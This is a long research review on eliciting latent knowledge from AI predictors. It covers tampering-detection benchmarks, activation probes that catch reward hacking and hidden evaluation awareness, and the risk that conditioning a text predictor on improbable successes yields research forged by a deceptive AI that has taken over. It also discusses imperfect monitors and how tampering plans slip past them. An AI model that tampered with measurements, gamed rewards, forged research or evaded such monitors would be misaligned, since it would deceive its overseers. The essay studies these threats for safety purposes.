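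| Functions | A program is correct | Results of test cases | 11% | 0.80 |

Each score in the last column is the chance that the model ranks a random example whose measurements are all positive above a random example with at least one negative measurement. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For tampering detection, Roger and colleagues used the same kind of score but compared real positives with fake ones. As an upper bound, they used models trained on the true outcomes, which the detection methods never saw in the untrusted set.

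Most of the methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). In probing for evidence of tampering, the probe learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. If the vault's description includes "Diamond" but the hardness is wrong, for example, someone may have tampered and missed a sensor. The hope is that the probe will also react to tampering that fools every sensor. Another method, dirtiness probing, trains the probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones and relies on fakes looking stranger than real successes.

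A third probing method, called probing after concept erasure, first removes from the activations the information that best separates all-positive measurements from the rest, then trains a probe to predict good results on the trusted set. Since the probe can't easily use the measurements, it may have to rely on information about the diamond. Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, leaves some untrusted examples out of part of the training so that the model is less likely to link signs of tampering to a good overall result. The simple baselines are training only on the trusted set and using the measurement predictor's own confidence.

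Results differed widely between datasets. On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in the main text that none of the four came close to the ceiling, but in a summary table that all four nearly reached it. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but stayed far below the almost perfect ceiling. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked fakes above real successes. Probing for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on text properties. On functions, the dataset closest to ordinary programming work, the baselines beat the more elaborate methods, and no method came close to the ceiling.

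Probing for evidence of tampering depends on failed attempts that resemble successful ones. The Alignment Research Center had already described how this could fail. An AI might install a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan would then stop the tampering, so no similar plan would tamper visibly. The benchmark's fakes are also much simpler than those a search might find, because the researchers wrote the tampering code and story prompts themselves rather than training an AI to tamper.

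### Reading newer models

A similar test is to make a model give answers that conflict with what it represents internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes usually recovered the correct answer whatever the model wrote, especially from the middle layers of the network. This supports the idea that a model can still represent the correct answer when its output is false. This case is easier than the vault, though, because the researchers chose the errors and had the right answers to check against.

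Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The interpretability company built probes that detect the signal quickly enough to monitor agents as they work. Reward hacking is more like the vault case than hand-written tampering is, because the agent's own choices produce the misleading score.

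Detectors that need no labelled examples would be especially useful in the vault, where people can't label tampering they fail to notice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Other tools read out concepts that a model uses on the way to its answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced one called the J++ lens, which revealed these concepts more reliably than the version it improved on.

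*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) also describes something close to a general reporter. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description, and rewarded both according to how accurate the reconstruction was. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They supported these findings with independent methods.

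Some entrants in the 2022 contest had suggested much the same approach, which rewards a reporter if another model can use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that the two models could hide information in the wording of an answer, so an untrue answer might still let the other model reconstruct the activations well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret, but in their tests the explanations became more informative as training went on.

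Since then, the need for such tools has grown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is a record too, and it may leave out what led to an answer. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. Lindsey adds that the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

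The benefit of an imperfect monitor depends on how the system chooses plans. Suppose a monitor in the SmartVault catches 19 out of 20 tampering plans and never rejects an honest one. With conditioning, the monitor would reduce the share of faked successes in the earlier example from about one in 950 to one in 19,000. But a search through 20 million random plans would still have a 63% chance of finding a tampering plan that the monitor misses, and if it found one, it would choose that plan over every honest one.

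## A text predictor asked for a paper that solves a hard problem

A user who asks a language model to continue a document supplies the opening. Unlike the SmartVault, which searches over actions, the model can explain that opening with anything that might have happened before the document appeared.

Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a request for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A user types the title of a paper that solves the problem and lets the model write the rest. If the model treated the title as true and had the necessary skill, the user would get a solution that nobody has yet found. The same reasoning applies to any problem of similar difficulty.

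### Two titles

Hubinger and colleagues tried this with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned using people's ratings of its answers. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next piece of text. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed and gave general advice about defining a system's goals. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The introduction promised principles and strategies but didn't state any.

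We would expect both continuations from a predictor that takes into account where documents come from. Most papers with such a grand title discuss the problem without solving it, and a specialist research group is more likely than an unknown author to make a serious attempt. But as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, the second sample shows only that the model predicted an article claiming a solution.

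The evidence is also thin because there is only one sample per prompt, though each was a first attempt, which rules out cherry-picking. The older base model davinci, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, produced mostly repetition and memorised passages at temperature zero. It too seemed to treat the bare title as false, writing that a full solution would take a lot of work, but adding "ARC Technical Report" didn't seem to help. The difference between the two GPT-3.5 samples may therefore be partly due to the fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues originally used a future date as their second example, but dropped it when further tests left them unsure whether the date had any effect.

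### From overclaiming to simulation

The most ordinary explanation for an impressive title is that the author is exaggerating or mistaken. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, describes a prompt in which "Alice" introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and then does well on a set of research tasks. The model might be imitating a researcher as good as she claims, an overconfident one who happened to do well on those tasks, or an AI that is only pretending to help. Adding proofs of 132 theorems to Alice's record makes overconfidence less likely, to the extent that mathematical ability correlates with research ability. Reports by other people are weaker evidence. A commenter pointed out that we would also see a company announce that it had solved alignment if the company were wrong and everybody believed it, and Jermyn agreed.

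The document might also be a joke. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a real textbook. Fiction is especially likely if the text is presented as coming from the future and the model treats all its text as coming from the present, because then somebody must have made it up. Inconsistencies also suggest fiction. For example, a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics may look like a scene from an animated film. Hubinger and colleagues expect parody to be a minor problem because further observations, such as detailed technical reviews of the textbook on other sites, can rule it out.

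Another explanation for the text, and the true one, is that a user wrote it as a prompt. Training data contain many prompts, and a document that is improbable enough may look more like a prompt than a report of real events. The model might then continue the prompt as a user would. Adding detail does little to rule out this explanation, because a user can type almost any detail. The exceptions are details that are easy to check but hard to produce, such as the factors of a very large number, and their absence could reveal that the text is a prompt.

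Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can hide from a capable model that it is reading a prompt. They hope models will learn to continue a prompt as though it had appeared in their training data. Developers have to achieve this anyway, because a model that merely extends prompts is of little use. But this would rule out only the most common kind of fabrication, leaving rarer kinds that fit the text just as well.

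An ordinary AI system might have written the document. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, generate an article on the future of AI and then the name of its author, which came out as "an AI writer". When they put the question about the author before the article, the output was "Sophia". The article's style may have changed the answer, but so may the position of the question, and fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to identify itself as an AI. The researchers later repeated the test and got different outputs.

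Their chess example is clearer. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two great players, while by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Asking for better work therefore makes an AI author more likely, and this effect grows as AI improves. A solution written by an AI can still be correct, just as a game played by a computer can be strong. Better AI raises both s, the chance of real success, and f, the chance of a fake. The faked share depends on how many of the AI systems able to write such a paper would write an honest one.

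In a special case, the model infers that it wrote the text itself. Any continuation is then a correct prediction, because whatever the model writes is what it would have written. Hubinger and colleagues find it hard to say what a model would do in this case.

A stranger possibility is that an AI wrote the paper to mislead its readers. In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a sequel to the post about Alice, Jermyn considers a prompt in which someone appears to solve alignment perfectly within a year. Such apparent success makes it much more likely that a deceptive AI has taken over and is faking the research. The fake paper would contain a subtle flaw, so that people who used its method to build an AI would lose control of that AI.

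james.lucassen and evhub suggest two reasons why an AI already in control of its own world might still forge papers. It might suspect that it exists only inside somebody's prediction, or it might expect people in other possible worlds to consult predictors about worlds like its own. If those people copied its research, its influence would spread to them, and a thousand years of forgery would be a small effort compared with that gain.

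The predictor only needs to represent the possibility that such an AI exists. It doesn't need to have seen text by one or be very capable itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare its output to advice from a human researcher who is trying hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher, but the comparison also implies that the predictor's imitation can't be cleverer than the predictor. The group thinks that hundreds of such researchers could still pose an existential risk.

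The last explanation is that the training data come from a simulation, whose operators can change what happens next. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a future AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence its output. Improbable conditions make this explanation more likely too, since the operators can easily arrange a convenient coincidence.

People in the predicted world might also conclude that they are in a simulation. If a company asked a model for an interview with Bill Gates and used the answers to make business decisions, the predicted Gates might work out what was happening, and it isn't clear how he would respond. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) adds that people in a less likely world have more reason to suspect a simulation. Even an honest researcher who suspected this might write something other than what the user wanted.

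The most likely explanation depends on how much the user specifies. The numbers in the table are invented. Each is the number of worlds, out of a billion imagined ones, in which a matching document exists for that reason. The table leaves out prompts written by users, on the assumption that developers have dealt with that problem, and it doesn't separate human authors from AI ones.

| Origin of the document | Title alone | Title and endorsements by named experts | The same, but within a month |
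|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming or mistaken author | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Parody or fiction | 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Manipulator | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Real solution | 1,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Share that are real solutions | 0.09% | 70% | 5% |

The endorsements exclude almost all the careless and joking authors but only half the real solutions, so the share of real solutions rises steeply. The deadline then makes every origin rarer except the manipulator, which already exists and can meet any deadline. A manipulator accounts for about one document in 11,000 in the first column and more than nine in ten in the last. The manipulator becomes a serious worry only for users who have excluded the ordinary fakes and still ask for something very unlikely.

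### How unlikely a condition can safely be

In the formula of james.lucassen and evhub from the first section, a condition that a manipulator would be sure to match multiplies the odds of a manipulator by 1/c, where c is the probability that the condition would come about naturally. With n as the prior probability that the world is natural, meaning that it contains no manipulator, the chance that the text comes from a natural world is

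nc / (nc + 1 − n).

If the prior chance of a natural world is n = 0.99 and the condition's probability in a natural world is c = 0.01, the chance of a natural world given the condition is 0.0099/0.0199, or about 50%. It rises to 91% if c is 10% and falls to 9% if c is 0.1%. A natural world and a manipulator are equally likely when c = (1 − n)/n, which is very close to the prior chance of a manipulator when that chance is small. If c is much lower than this, the predictor will mostly return a manipulator's text.

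Hubinger and colleagues apply this to users who try to describe a safer world. Suppose a user conditions on news of a disaster that destroys the factories where AI chips are made. The disaster would make it harder to build a dangerous AI afterwards, but a manipulator that already existed could have faked the news. Conditioning on future events cannot push the probability of manipulation below the probability that a manipulator exists at the start, and uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could make that probability quite high. The method is therefore safest in a world where misaligned AI is rare, and people have the least need for it there.

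Hubinger and colleagues go further and say that conditioning on a good alignment solution should always raise the probability of malign superintelligence. This is true only if a world with such an AI is more likely than a natural world to produce the solution. If the AI had taken over and had no interest in publishing, the paper would be less likely to appear, and seeing it would lower the probability of such an AI.

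james.lucassen and evhub argue that accepting a 50% chance of reading a manipulator's paper can be better than the alternatives. They assume that a paper from a natural world solves the problem and that one from a manipulator causes disaster. Carrying out the same plan in reality succeeds with probability c, which is 1% in the example, so a user with no better option raises the chance of success from 1% to 50% by asking the predictor. Rearranging the formula shows that asking the predictor is better whenever c is below 2 − 1/n, which is impossible if n is 0.5 or less.

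james.lucassen and evhub also give a rule for cases in which there is another way to succeed. A user should never choose a condition whose probability is below the odds of a manipulator multiplied by the odds that the alternative would work. If a manipulator has odds of 1 to 99 and the alternative has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, the limit is 4/99, or about 4%. With a 20% chance of success it falls to about 0.25%. These limits are where the user merely breaks even, and the two writers advise staying well away from them. The rule also treats failure and manipulation as equally bad. A user who could survive a failure and try again should be more cautious.

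Splitting a request across separate runs can help. For example, if a condition with a natural probability of 1% consists of two independent steps of 10% each, asking for both at once leaves a 50% chance of a natural world. Asking for each in a separate run leaves a 91% chance each time, and about an 82% chance that both are natural, because the second run starts from the original prior. The gain disappears if the user pastes the first result into the second prompt. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a year's research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the combined condition becomes more suspicious.

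The possibility of a simulation sets a second limit in the same way. If h is the prior probability of a simulation whose operators would produce the user's record, h is added to 1 − n in the denominator and remains there however improbable the condition becomes. Users may be able to reduce the chance of a manipulator by asking about a time before powerful AI existed, but a simulation can be set in any period. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think conditions can't solve this problem. They would prefer a predictor that considers only the actual, physical process that collected its data, though they don't know how to ensure they get one. They don't estimate h.

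### Whether a manipulator could guess the condition

These limits assume that q, the chance that a faked record shows exactly this success, is close to 1 for a manipulator. The exact wording of a prompt is very improbable, but this doesn't undermine the argument because, as with Price's lottery number, it is improbable under every explanation, and only the ratio of these probabilities matters. The argument depends on whether a manipulator can predict what users will ask for better than chance.

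Adam Jermyn objected that a manipulator might have to guess which condition the user would choose. In the comments on james.lucassen and evhub's post, he proposed ensuring this by preparing ten conditions that would work equally well and picking one at random. A manipulator that knew all ten could still match the chosen one at most one time in ten. The user could instead choose among 1,000 weather patterns if each would nudge politics in the predicted world in a helpful direction.

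In reply, james.lucassen gave an example with four possible interventions, each with a natural probability of ¼. If the user conditions on one that the manipulator foresees, the odds of manipulation are multiplied by four. If the user picks among the four at random, the manipulator matches the choice only a quarter of the time, as often as a natural world does, so the odds don't change. But the four have to be mutually exclusive, or the manipulator could bring about several at once. Four exclusive events with a probability of ¼ each cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway and the user gains nothing by asking.

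The example then becomes more realistic, giving each intervention a probability of ⅛. The manipulator still matches a random choice a quarter of the time, but a natural world matches it an eighth of the time, so the odds of manipulation double. They would also double if the user conditioned on "one of the four happens", which has a probability of ½. In general, choosing at random among k exclusive conditions, each with probability c, multiplies the odds by 1/(kc), where kc is the probability that one of them occurs. Random choice lowers q, but the user could get the same benefit from a vaguer condition with a higher s.

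Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that serves their purpose. But james.lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice, because it might help in more complicated cases.

Choosing a pattern at random may still be useful in practice, because a prompt has to contain particular text, and "any of these 1,000 weather patterns" is hard to express as a set of news reports. If each pattern has a natural probability of one in a million, a predictable choice multiplies the odds of manipulation by a million. A random choice among the 1,000 multiplies them by only a thousand, the same factor as the vague condition.

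A manipulator also needs a motive and the means. Some AI systems that take over might have no interest in other worlds, and others might not foresee that anyone would ask about alignment research. Both possibilities lower q, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that the limit on safe conditions falls in proportion.

### Less dramatic explanations

Readers were already debating improbable conditions in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*. One commenter argued that if our present world is safe but very unlikely to lead to some future, more of that future's probability must come from worlds with a different past, and that many of those worlds are dangerous. Jermyn asked why an AI staging strange events should be more likely than people happening to do something strange.

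A different past can be harmless. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model given an unusually good paper might infer a world where alignment research is simply further along. This would limit how improbable the paper could seem, and so how weird the predictions could get.

In the formula, such worlds count towards s, because c covers every natural way of meeting the condition. Suppose the paper has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing if the field is about as advanced as its publications suggest. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the field is secretly far ahead, in which case the paper would have a 10% chance of appearing. This second possibility adds 1 in 10,000 to c, making it about 100 times larger. If the prior chance of a manipulator is one in a million, the chance of a natural world rises from 50% to 99%. If the prior chance is one in 100, the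 chance of a natural world rises only from 0.01% to 1%.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues that a model conditioned on there being many paperclips will predict that somebody bought them in a shop, not that an AI devoted itself to making them, because conditioning favours likely causes over effective ones. This counts against exotic explanations but doesn't particularly favour honest success, because exaggeration is also likely, and a more advanced field may produce more papers that exaggerate.

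Mild explanations may also become scarcer as predictors learn more. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that observes Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he wants to be near his family. If its data also showed that he grew up there, it would have to rule that out and might infer an earthquake instead. Similarly, a predictor with thorough knowledge of alignment research might assign almost no probability to hidden progress. Its s would then be lower than a less informed model's, and the extreme explanations would become more likely.

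### Whether text models infer causes at all

Another commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* doubted that a language model would work out a world behind the text. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. The commenter thought that no model could simulate a whole planet with any accuracy, and that a capable one would account for this by comparing several rough theories instead. Jermyn replied that "simulation" was meant loosely. The model might represent human thinking in detail, along with some basic physical facts, such as that bodies are fragile, without representing individual cells.

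The argument about faked records requires even less than this. A historian can suspect that a letter is forged without reconstructing the century it claims to come from, and a model could similarly assign some probability to forgery by comparing several rough theories. It would still have to connect the text to possible causes and assign a lower probability to real success when the problem is harder.

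If a model doesn't do this, f, q and s describe proportions of texts instead of probabilities of events. Overclaiming papers and parodies remain likely continuations because the training data contain many of both. A manipulator would matter only to the extent that texts about manipulators, most of them stories or speculation, tend to follow titles like the user's. The limit set by n would no longer apply, because it requires the model to assign a probability to a manipulator really existing and to update that probability correctly.

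We can't tell from the GPT-3.5 samples which description is right, because a model that had only learned that grand titles often precede cautious introductions would also have produced text denying that a solution exists. A better test would make success rarer while keeping the style of the document fixed. Showing chatbots evidence of surprising events comes closer to this, but developers have fine-tuned those models too. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how far a model still behaves like a conditioned predictor after training on human ratings.

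## Choosing conditions and training data that favour honest success

A user who can't read a predictor's latent knowledge can still choose what to ask for, and a developer can choose what the predictor learns from. Both choices affect the four numbers that determine the faked share: the prior chance of fakery (f), the chance that a fake shows exactly the requested record (q), the prior chance of real success (s) and the chance that real success leaves that record (r). A remedy works if it makes fq smaller relative to sr. Many remedies shrink both, so they help in some cases and harm in others.

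### Asking for less

Requesting a more modest success raises s. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a list of conditions, each less likely than the one before, measuring how much the output improves from one to the next, and stopping when it no longer improves. Past that point, a more impressive condition makes fakery more likely without producing better work, because the predictor has reached the limit of its ability.

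This method cannot produce some successes. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditions could safely produce work as good as any conceivable group of humans could do, but a predictor would predict that anything better came from an AI. The method also depends on the user judging the output correctly, because a user who mistakes a well-made fake for an improvement will go too far down the list.

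A user can also raise the chance of honest success by describing success more broadly. james.lucassen and evhub recommend the broadest condition that is still sufficient. Suppose ten laboratories are equally likely to find a cure. Naming one of them in the prompt divides r by ten, because nine in ten real cures would come from the other laboratories. A manipulator that foresees the prompt can use the right name, so its q stays close to 1. Leaving the name out makes honest success ten times more likely relative to manipulation.

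A condition can also be too broad. A bare title, for example, could belong to the work of a careless author or a parodist, so the user should keep any details that such writers would struggle to supply.

james.lucassen and evhub point out that the user needs only a written solution. The people in the predicted world don't have to carry it out, so a plan that would use up all their chances of acting on the result can still be a good condition. Hindsight may help as well. If researchers chose one approach over a better one for accidental reasons, a world in which they chose the better one isn't very improbable, and the user can ask what they found there.

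### Short spans and parallel requests

A manipulator may already exist when the predicted period begins, or it may arise later. With a weak condition and a thousand years of predicted history, the main danger is that one arises during the period, but over ten years that risk may be small. Shortening the span therefore lowers f. It also lowers s unless the user asks for a smaller achievement, since a decade of progress rarely happens in a month.

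Users could make up for this by dividing a large problem into parts and asking for the parts in parallel. This gives them more research in total, but it doesn't help when each step depends on the last. They would then have to paste each result into the next prompt, which makes the condition less likely each time. Suppose a user pastes in a year's research as though it had appeared overnight, asks for another year's worth, and repeats the process. If each instalment has a one-in-ten chance of appearing so suddenly, three have a one-in-1,000 chance. With a 1% prior chance of a manipulator, the chance of a natural world falls to 91% after the first instalment, 50% after the second and 9% after the third.

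Hubinger and colleagues note that this can't go on forever, because the predictor will eventually conclude that a model like itself wrote the instalments. That conclusion would be correct, but the predictor may still expect such a model to be dangerous.

Parallel requests avoid the compounding, but their risks still add up. If each has an independent chance p of returning a manipulator's text, the user should expect one such text in about 1/p requests. At 1%, a hundred requests have a 63% chance of including at least one. The risk grows more slowly if the requests share their uncertainty. In the extreme case, the predictor is certain whether manipulators exist and only the user is unsure, so a hundred requests are no more dangerous than one. james.lucassen and evhub warn that a manipulator could prevent this by hiding its traces from the internet. The predictor would then remain uncertain,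 and only some of its samples would contain the manipulator.

Taking the majority answer from several similar requests might reduce the danger, but only if a single malign answer cannot do harm before the answers are compared.

### One request or two

james.lucassen and evhub work out when to divide a plan, using an example with two independent steps. The easy step has a 90% chance of success and the hard step has a 10% chance. As before, a text from a natural world works and a text from a manipulator causes failure. The table gives the results when n, the prior chance of a natural world, is 90%.

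| Approach | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for both steps in one request | 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.1) | 44.8% |
| Do the easy step in reality, ask for the hard one | 0.9 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1) | 42.6% |
| Ask for each step in a separate request | 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.1) × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1) | 42.2% |
| Do both steps in reality | 0.9 × 0.1 | 9.0% |
| Ask for the easy step, do the hard one in reality | 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.1) × 0.1 | 8.9% |

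The joint request is safer than making the two requests separately because any request can return a manipulator's text, however easy the condition. Asking for the easy step by itself carries an 11% risk of manipulation, while adding it to the request for the hard step raises the risk only from 52.6% to 55.2%.

To see when this holds, let x₁ and x₂ be the two chances of success and let k = (1 − n)/n be the odds of a manipulator before any condition. The joint request then succeeds with probability

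x₁x₂ / (x₁x₂ + k),

and the separate requests both succeed with probability

x₁x₂ / ((x₁ + k)(x₂ + k)).

The numerators are the same, so the fraction with the smaller denominator is larger. The second denominator expands to x₁x₂ + k(x₁ + x₂) + k², which is larger than the first whenever x₁ + x₂ + k is more than 1. In the example, this sum is about 1.11.

Separate requests are better when both steps are fairly hard and manipulators are fairly unlikely. If each step has a 30% chance, the plan still has a 9% chance and the joint request still succeeds 44.8% of the time, but separate requests succeed 53% of the time. The original pair is a borderline case because 0.9 and 0.1 add up to exactly 1. The joint request does better for any n below 1, but when n is 99% it succeeds 89.9% of the time, compared with 89.8% for separate requests.

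Doing one step in reality and conditioning on the other is never better than conditioning on both, because the real attempt at the easy step fails one time in ten, whereas the joint condition selects worlds in which it worked. Doing both steps in reality would be the best choice only if the whole plan had a better than 89% chance of working.

These figures assume independent steps. If solving the hard step guaranteed the easy one, the plan's chance would rise from 9% to 10%, and the joint request would succeed 47.4% of the time. The figures also assume that the predictor itself is uncertain about manipulators. If it were certain and the 90% described only the user's uncertainty, no condition would change the probability it assigns to manipulators, and the user would succeed 90% of the time with either one request or two.

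### Worlds without powerful AI

A user might try to lower f by describing a world in which AI progress has stopped. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a catastrophic solar flare, a slump in AI research, or a nuclear war that leaves enough researchers alive to continue their work. Like the destruction of the chip factories, these events guard only against new manipulators, and their improbability lowers s.

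Whether this helps depends on how likely each kind of manipulator is. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would prevent any new manipulator from arising. Without the condition, there is a 30% chance that a new one will arise. If there is a 0.1% chance that a manipulator already exists, conditioning on the disaster cuts the total risk from 30% to 2%. If that chance is 5%, the same condition raises the total risk from about 34% to 51%.

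Another option is to accept that an AI may write the paper and try to make that AI trustworthy. The user could describe a world where developers coordinate better, or where they all use a method that seems safe. If this works, some of the likely fakes become honest successes. However, the user needs a good idea of what a safe method would be. If the predictor is certain that a method would fail, a report that it succeeded only makes mistakes and manipulation more likely.

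Asking about the past should lower f further, because powerful AI was less likely to exist then. But a model trained on recent text has already learned what happened. If a user tells a model trained on data up to 2022 that there was a nuclear war in 2020, it might infer that the report is fiction or that someone has tampered with the records. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that prompting a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

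### Corroboration and proof

Corroborating documents are meant to lower q for ordinary fakers more than they lower r. For a textbook that claims to solve alignment, Hubinger and colleagues suggest including evidence that it was online on several days other than April 1, news reports, and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers.

A parodist couldn't supply the cryptographic signatures, because anyone can check a signature and forging one without the signer's private key is practically impossible. But the user couldn't supply them either, since real researchers would have to endorse a book that doesn't exist. If the prompt leaves the signatures out, the predictor fills the gap with whatever seems most plausible, and their absence could also reveal that the prompt is made up.

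Adding more documents to the condition also makes it less probable, and they provide little extra evidence if one manipulator could have produced them all. james.lucassen and evhub leave open whether even carefully written documents would look fake to a very capable model.

Another approach is to request outputs that a machine can check, so that the source of the text matters less. The user asks for a formal proof and accepts it only if a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, approves it. A false proof would almost never pass, so q is close to zero. If a manipulator writes a correct proof, the theorem is still true and the record is honest.

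With this method, the user can ask only for things that a program can verify. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2023 that this excluded almost everything people would want from a powerful AI. The method works much better for proving a theorem than for getting advice on how to run a laboratory. Even for a theorem, the checker may have a bug, or the formal statement may differ from what the user meant. The output could also contain text that influences its readers, which proof checkers don't test for.

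### Marking text with its source and date

Developers could label each training document with its source and date. A user could then specify an article from a particular journal and year, instead of relying on a title to suggest them. This should lower q for ordinary fakes, since a parody of a research paper seldom appears on a serious journal's website. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) proposed a similar scheme with descriptive tags, but gave only toy examples.

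Hubinger and colleagues would insert the labels at random points in the text, between special markers. A user could then stop generation at any point and have the model predict the label. If the model gave a high probability that a supposed cure came from a humour site, the user would know that the condition had selected for parody.

Date labels could also help with requests about the future, which models may treat as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But the pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

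Labels are records too, and can be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise developers to commit publicly to training only on genuine labels. Users could still put invented labels in their prompts if the model has learned to predict its training data rather than the prompts people give it.

Labels can also mislead a model when some kinds of text lack them. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* gives an example in which most of the training texts with author labels are academic papers, so naming any author might make the output academic, whatever that person usually writes. According to the essay, a model asked for a news article from 2030 might also still draw on science fiction, because its training data contains no real articles from that year.

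### What trained models do with labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's name before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained this way on 160 billion tokens (pieces of text), averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without the names scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

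Labels in the prompt also changed the model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the questions followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when they followed the address of a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses worked too, including one for a quiz site. The model had never seen a page from that site, so it must have responded to what the name suggested. This is useful for a user who wants a certain kind of text, but it also means that a false label can be effective.

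Gao and colleagues also replaced every website name with a random string, and the average score was again 56.7%. This suggests that marking which documents belonged together was enough to speed up learning, and that trust in particular sources had little to do with it. Each result comes from a single training run, although the researchers expected little variation between runs.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested several kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Only full web addresses sped up learning. The model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained without them on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the two final models scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. The researchers could not reproduce the gain from the two-stage method of Gao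 and colleagues, possibly because they used different data and tests.

Labels for topic and format did not speed up learning in this study, but they steered the output well. The researchers could strengthen the effect by exaggerating the difference between the model's predictions with and without a label. They caution that the exaggerated predictions are no longer faithful probabilities. Anyone using the formula for the faked share would therefore have to avoid this technique.

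In a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that finely graded quality scores helped as much as web addresses, and that detailed topic labels helped somewhat less. Coarse versions of both made no noticeable difference. Combining addresses with quality scores helped early in training, but by the end the model did about as well as one trained without labels.

Training with labels may even weaken a predictor's ability to work out where a text came from. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes models trained on artificial languages with known hidden rules. Those trained with labels were worse at inferring the rules from short prompts and caught up only on longer ones. A predictor has to make this kind of inference to recognise a fake whose label is missing or false.

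*MAPLE* (2026) provides the evidence most closely related to factual accuracy. It uses news text and questions whose correct answers depend on the place. Keeping source labels during training gave a "modest but consistent benefit" over supplying them only in the prompt. *MAPLE* suggests testing publication dates in the same way, with questions such as who is president.

Developers already use labels at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained with each document's type, language, domain and source placed before its text. But the experiments on labels measure learning speed, style, quality and, in one case, local facts, not whether a trustworthy source label makes a model more likely to continue a record of an improbable success as though the success were real. A researcher could test this by varying the label and the difficulty of the achievement while keeping the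 rest of the record fixed.

### Training only on the past

Developers can lower f for manipulators by leaving recent text out of the training data. Text from before the computer age contains no writing by AI systems and gives a model little reason to expect any. Hubinger and colleagues see two main drawbacks: the developer can't use all the available data, and the user can't ask about later events. They add that a capable model might infer from its own existence that AI has been invented, whatever its training text contains.

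*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after each model's cutoff. An answer was strictly correct if it gave the right year and added information that wasn't in the question, while a more lenient score required only the added information.

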